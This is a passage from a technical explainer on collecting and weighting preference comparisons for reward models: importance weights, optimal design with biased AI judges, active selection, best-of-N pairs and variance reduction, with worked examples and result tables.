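If the pairs come from the target distribution, their unweighted average loss estimates the target loss, and a misspecified model converges to its best approximation on that distribution. In the running example with a curved reward, ratings of target responses give the slope $1+2\delta c$, as full weights do. The rating noise contributes a variance of only $s^2/n$, whereas full weights increase this variance 5.4-fold at $c=1$.

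Sampling comparisons from the target policy requires new labels. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled pairs from the reference distribution, rewards are standard normal, and the target is the tilted policy at $\beta=1$. The product weight, which makes both responses follow the target, leaves an effective sample size of 14%, or about 1,350 pairs. Labelling 1,350 fresh pairs from the policy would give about the same precision and would require generating 2,700 responses. Weighting needs no further labels if the 10,000 already exist, but collecting reference pairs in order to weight them takes more than seven times as many labels as sampling from the target directly. At $\beta=0.5$, the 10,000 pairs are nominally equivalent to about 3 fresh ones, so labelling even a small number of fresh pairs is better than weighting.

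For best-of-16, the 10,000 pairs are worth about 150 fresh ones. Each fresh pair consists of two winners and requires generating 32 responses, so the developer needs about 4,700 responses in total.

Fresh labels go out of date when the policy changes, and they don't solve every problem that weights have. In the earlier example where repeated refitting failed to converge, refitting only on fresh responses from each new policy would give the same slopes with less noise.

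Matching the target distribution exactly can also waste labels, because two best-of-16 winners tend to resemble each other. In the running example, when the linear model is correct, a comparison between two winners carries about half as much information about the slope as a comparison between two reference responses. If the model is correct, the developer should therefore choose pairs by how informative their labels are about the parameters, whether or not the pairs resemble the target.

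### Choosing pairs by their effect on the policy

The study of which observations to collect is called optimal design. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* applies it to a reward that is linear in fixed features, $r_\theta(y)=\phi(y)^\top\theta$. If the fitted parameters are off by $h$, the error on a response is $\phi(y)^\top h$. The loss from tilting with wrong scores is approximately the variance of that error under the policy, divided by $2\beta$, which now becomes

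$$\text{loss}\approx\tfrac12\,h^\top G\,h,\qquad G=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\big[\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi}(\phi)\big].$$

The matrix $G$ measures how much each parameter affects the policy. If all the responses the policy might give to a prompt have the same value of a feature, that feature's parameter gets a zero in $G$, because an error in it shifts all their scores equally.

With a correct model, the covariance of the fitted parameters is about the inverse of the total information matrix $\mathcal I$ of the labelled pairs. The expected loss is therefore about

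$$\Phi=\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big(G\,\mathcal I^{-1}\big),$$

and the design picks the pairs that make $\Phi$ smallest. A similar trace appeared in the bounds of Ge and colleagues, who took the training distribution as given. Here the developer chooses it.

The usual alternative is D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of $\mathcal I$. This shrinks the overall volume of uncertainty about the parameters, whether or not they affect the policy. Suppose there are two parameters, each comparison gives information about only one of them, and an error in the first increases the loss nine times as much as an equal error in the second. D-optimal design splits the labels evenly, whereas the policy-weighted criterion puts 75% of them on the first parameter, which lowers the expected loss by 20%.

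The paper's own version, called NAOD, also handles labels from an AI judge with systematic biases. It models the judge's log odds as the true reward difference plus a bias term, and counts only the information about the reward that remains after estimating the bias. In one example, with a reward parameter $\theta$ and a bias parameter $a$, the judge's log odds are $4\theta+2a$ for one type of comparison and $2\theta-4a$ for the other. A design that ignores the need to estimate the bias chooses only the first type, because $\theta$ has a larger coefficient there. But those labels reveal only the sum $4\theta+2a$, so they add nothing to what human labels show about $\theta$. NAOD gives two thirds of the judge labels to the first type and one third to the second. With as many human labels as judge labels, the first design's expected loss is 2.1 times NAOD's.

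The researchers tested 17 AI judges on archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They measured the policy's loss relative to a reward model fitted to separate human data.

| How pairs were chosen | Policy loss (thousandths) | Accuracy on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Highest entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
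| Policy-weighted, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's loss was 59% lower than random selection's, although accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the benefit. But the policy-weighted design that ignored judge bias did worse than D-optimal design, so the experiment doesn't show that policy weighting helps by itself. The reward models were also very small, with two-dimensional summaries of the text for each judge, and the experiment measured the policy's loss against another fitted model.

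NAOD also needs a good description of the judge's bias. In a simulation where the researchers learned this description from past data, the simpler design did better when past data were scarce. NAOD did better once there were about twice as many past observations as new judge labels.

### Choosing pairs that are still in doubt

A design can also adapt to the labels as they come in. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from the observation that a wide confidence interval doesn't matter if it lies entirely on one side of zero, because the developer already knows which response is better. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

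$$D(z)-|\hat\Delta(z)|,$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated reward difference for pair $z$ and $D$ is the half-width of its confidence interval. This is the amount by which the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero.

In an example with $d$ unrelated pairs, one pair has a small reward gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule based only on interval width keeps labelling all the pairs until the small-gap pair is settled, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule takes on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

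Zhao and Jun tested the rule with best-of-8 selection. They trained a linear reward model on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model, using human-labelled pairs chosen in batches of 50 from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. The reward model then picked one of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, evaluated the picks. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule beat all five alternatives at all three labelling budgets, according to both. Its lead was smaller over D-optimal design than over selective sampling, which takes the first pair whose lower confidence bound is below a threshold. Some of the confidence intervals for the improvement included zero.

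The result is encouraging, but the rule is designed to order every pair correctly, which best-of-N doesn't require. Ordering a pair with gap $\varepsilon$ correctly takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, and getting it wrong loses at most $\varepsilon$ in reward. As labelling continues, the rule therefore uses more labels on pairs that matter less to the selected response. Zhao and Jun reject the usual measure, the reward lost by picking the wrong response, because it ignores the order of the remaining responses. But that measure is closer to the goal for someone who only wants to select a good response.

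### Training on best-of-N pairs

The developer can also shift the training data towards good responses by using the best of $N$ candidates as the chosen response in each pair. Pukdee and colleagues analyse how large $N$ should be.

A larger $N$ widens the margins (score gaps) that the fit converges to. When the rejected responses are drawn independently, the gap between the median response and the 90th percentile grows from 0.6 for $N=2$ to the 8.8 given earlier for $N=16$. Reversing the order of two responses then takes a larger estimation error. This helps best-of-N but not necessarily the tilted policy.

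The disadvantage is that the comparisons cover fewer kinds of pairs. If one side of every comparison is the best of sixteen responses, two mediocre responses are rarely compared directly, and the data link them only through comparisons with better responses. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity, which is low if two reward models can agree on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. The estimation error in their accuracy bound shrinks in proportion to $N^2$ times the connectivity, but connectivity can fall exponentially with $N$.

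Whether this loss matters depends on which links disappear. When the best of $N$ candidates is paired with a random one of the others, both responses come from the bottom half of the distribution in 25% of pairs for $N=2$ and about 1 in 65,000 for $N=16$. But the share of pairs with both responses in the top 10% rises from 1% to 5%. If the reward model will be used for best-of-N selection, the lost links are mostly among responses it would never pick.

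The experimental results are consistent with this. On synthetic data with a test set that covered all responses evenly, larger $N$ was better when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, $N=2$ matched or beat the larger values, and with 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10% higher than for $N=8$. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, small $N$ matched larger $N$ with more pairs but never beat it. Training on 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, so $N=16$ needed a quarter as many labelled pairs but twice as many generated responses (32,768 against 16,384).

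Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small $N$ when generation is the bottleneck. This assumes that picking the best of sixteen takes about as much effort as one label. They say that a knockout tournament finds the best response in about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds, and the tournament needs $N-1$ comparisons, or 15 for $N=16$. If annotators can only compare two responses at a time, the 2,048 pairs take 30,720 judgements, while the 8,192 ordinary pairs take one each. A large $N$ saves labelling effort only if the judge can pick a winner almost at a glance, as may be possible with images.

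A developer can also change the distribution that candidates are drawn from. The margin between two responses grows with the share of candidates between them in quality. With $N=4$, two responses at the 50th and 60th percentiles have a margin of about 0.5. Adding candidates of intermediate quality so that the better response moves to the 80th percentile raises the margin to 1.4. In a test on safety data, oversampling low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while oversampling high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. This fits the idea that mediocre responses help separate harmful answers from acceptable ones.

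### When informative comparisons mislead

The calculations behind optimal design assume a correct model. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated what happens when the model is wrong. Their simulated participants chose between no change and a gamble, such as a 50% chance of winning 10 dollars and a 50% chance of losing 10. The researchers compared picking gambles at random with an adaptive method that picked each new gamble from a set of 200 to be as informative as possible about the parameters.

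When simulated participants followed expected utility theory, which the fitted model also assumed, adaptive and random sampling both reached the best possible predictions, but adaptive sampling got there sooner. In other simulations, participants followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes human choices better but which the fitted model couldn't reproduce. In these runs of 100 choices, averaged across 1,000 simulations, adaptive sampling led to systematically higher error on the full set of gambles than random sampling. The excess error was generally larger when the model was further from the truth.

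This follows from the theory of misspecified models, because selecting comparisons changes the best approximation just as weighting does. The slope estimate is most precise, for instance, when the rated responses are as far apart as possible. In the running example, rating only responses at $x=-3$ and $x=3$ cuts the variance of the slope to a ninth of $s^2/n$. But the true rewards there are $-3+9\delta$ and $3+9\delta$, so the slope converges to 1 whatever $\delta$ is. With a target centred on $c=2$, this differs from the best slope by $4\delta$, the same error as in an equal-weight fit to reference responses.

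Rating responses at $x=1$ and $x=3$ instead gives a slope of $1+4\delta$, the best on the target, with a variance of $s^2/n$. The match is exact only for a quadratic curve, but it suggests a sensible compromise of restricting the candidates to responses near the target and optimizing the design over those.

Sloman and colleagues suggest adding some exploratory choices to the adaptive ones, or fitting a model that expects noisier answers. The second remedy reduced the excess error in their simulations. However, they measured error by the probability the model assigned to the observed answers, and this measure penalizes the same mistake less when the model expects more noise. Lower error on it doesn't necessarily mean that the model would select better responses.

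AI judges can cause the same problem even if the reward model is correct. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* points out that a judge's errors may cancel on average across the reference distribution but not across the pairs a developer selects. A judge calibrated on the reference distribution can therefore bias a reward model fitted to the selected pairs.

### Reducing variance without new labels

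Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the pairs and weights unchanged and reduce the noise in the fit. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), uses the fact that developers usually know which language model generated the training responses and can generate as many more unlabelled responses from it as they like.

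The developer first trains an auxiliary preference model on the labelled pairs. It can be larger than the reward model, or can predict preferences without assigning scores, which allows for intransitive preferences. Let $\bar\ell_\theta$ be the reward model's loss on a pair, averaged over the two possible labels with the auxiliary model's probabilities. The new objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell_i(\theta)-\bar\ell_{\theta,i}\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{new pairs}}\big[\bar\ell_\theta\big],$$

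where the new pairs come from the reference policy. The two added terms have the same average if the developer has the right reference policy, so they cancel in expectation, even if the auxiliary model is poor. If the auxiliary model is good, subtracting $\bar\ell_{\theta,i}$ removes the variation that comes from which pairs happened to be in the dataset.

Ye and colleagues prove that if the reward or preference model is misspecified, VRPO lowers the variance and mean squared error of the fitted parameters and the policy's shortfall from the optimum. If both models are correct, VRPO makes no difference in large samples, because a correct model's gradient averages to zero over the possible labels of every pair, leaving no variation between pairs to remove. A misspecified model's gradient averages to zero only over the whole distribution, so the particular sample of pairs adds noise that VRPO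 can reduce.

In the running example, this noise is the curved part of the reward, which adds $10\delta^2$ to the $s^2$ in the variance when the weights are equal. A perfect auxiliary model would lower the variance by only 2.4% at $\delta=0.05$ and $s=1$, but by 71% at $\delta=0.5$. In both cases the slope would still converge to 1, because the added terms don't change the average loss. VRPO therefore reduces variance under misspecification but doesn't change the bias on the target. A developer could remove the bias by taking the new pairs from the target instead and putting importance weights on the bracket, but the label noise would again have uneven weights.

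On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, judges preferred the VRPO-trained policy's responses to those of nine baselines between 53% of the time, which is close to an even split, and 98%. The method also needs a good auxiliary model, and a developer who has one could consider using it directly for selection, unless it is too slow or doesn't produce scores.

DIAL (2025) adapts a reward model to a new kind of response without needing labels for those responses. It trains on labelled pairs from a source domain and adds a loss that encourages the network to represent source responses and the new, target responses similarly. This can work if preferences depend on the shared features in the same way in both domains. It would fail in the earlier example of confident answers that become less reliable after reinforcement learning, because a network that represented confident answers the same way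 in both domains would score the less reliable ones too high.

### What each option costs

| Option | New labels | New responses | Main assumption | Effect on a wrong model's best approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting existing pairs | None | None | The reference covers the target, and the weights are accurate | Moves it to the target |
| Fresh target pairs | One per pair | Two per pair, or $2N$ for best-of-N | The developer can sample the target | Moves it to the target |
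| Policy-weighted design | Fewer than random selection, if the model is right | A pool to choose from | A correct model and a rough first estimate of it | Moves it to wherever the chosen pairs lie |
| Labelling pairs in doubt | As above | A pool to choose from | A correct model | As above |
| Best-of-N pairs with large $N$ | Few, if picking a winner is easy | $N$ per pair | A judge who reliably finds the best response | Moves it towards the top and stretches the scores |
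| VRPO | None | Many, from the reference | A known reference policy and a good auxiliary model | None |
| DIAL | None | Some, from the target | Shared features predict preferences equally well in both domains | Depends on which features the network keeps |

Several of these options can be combined. A developer with a modest labelling budget could sample candidates from the current policy, choose most of the pairs with the policy-weighted criterion, and pick the rest at random. Any random pairs held out of the fit can also serve as a test set.
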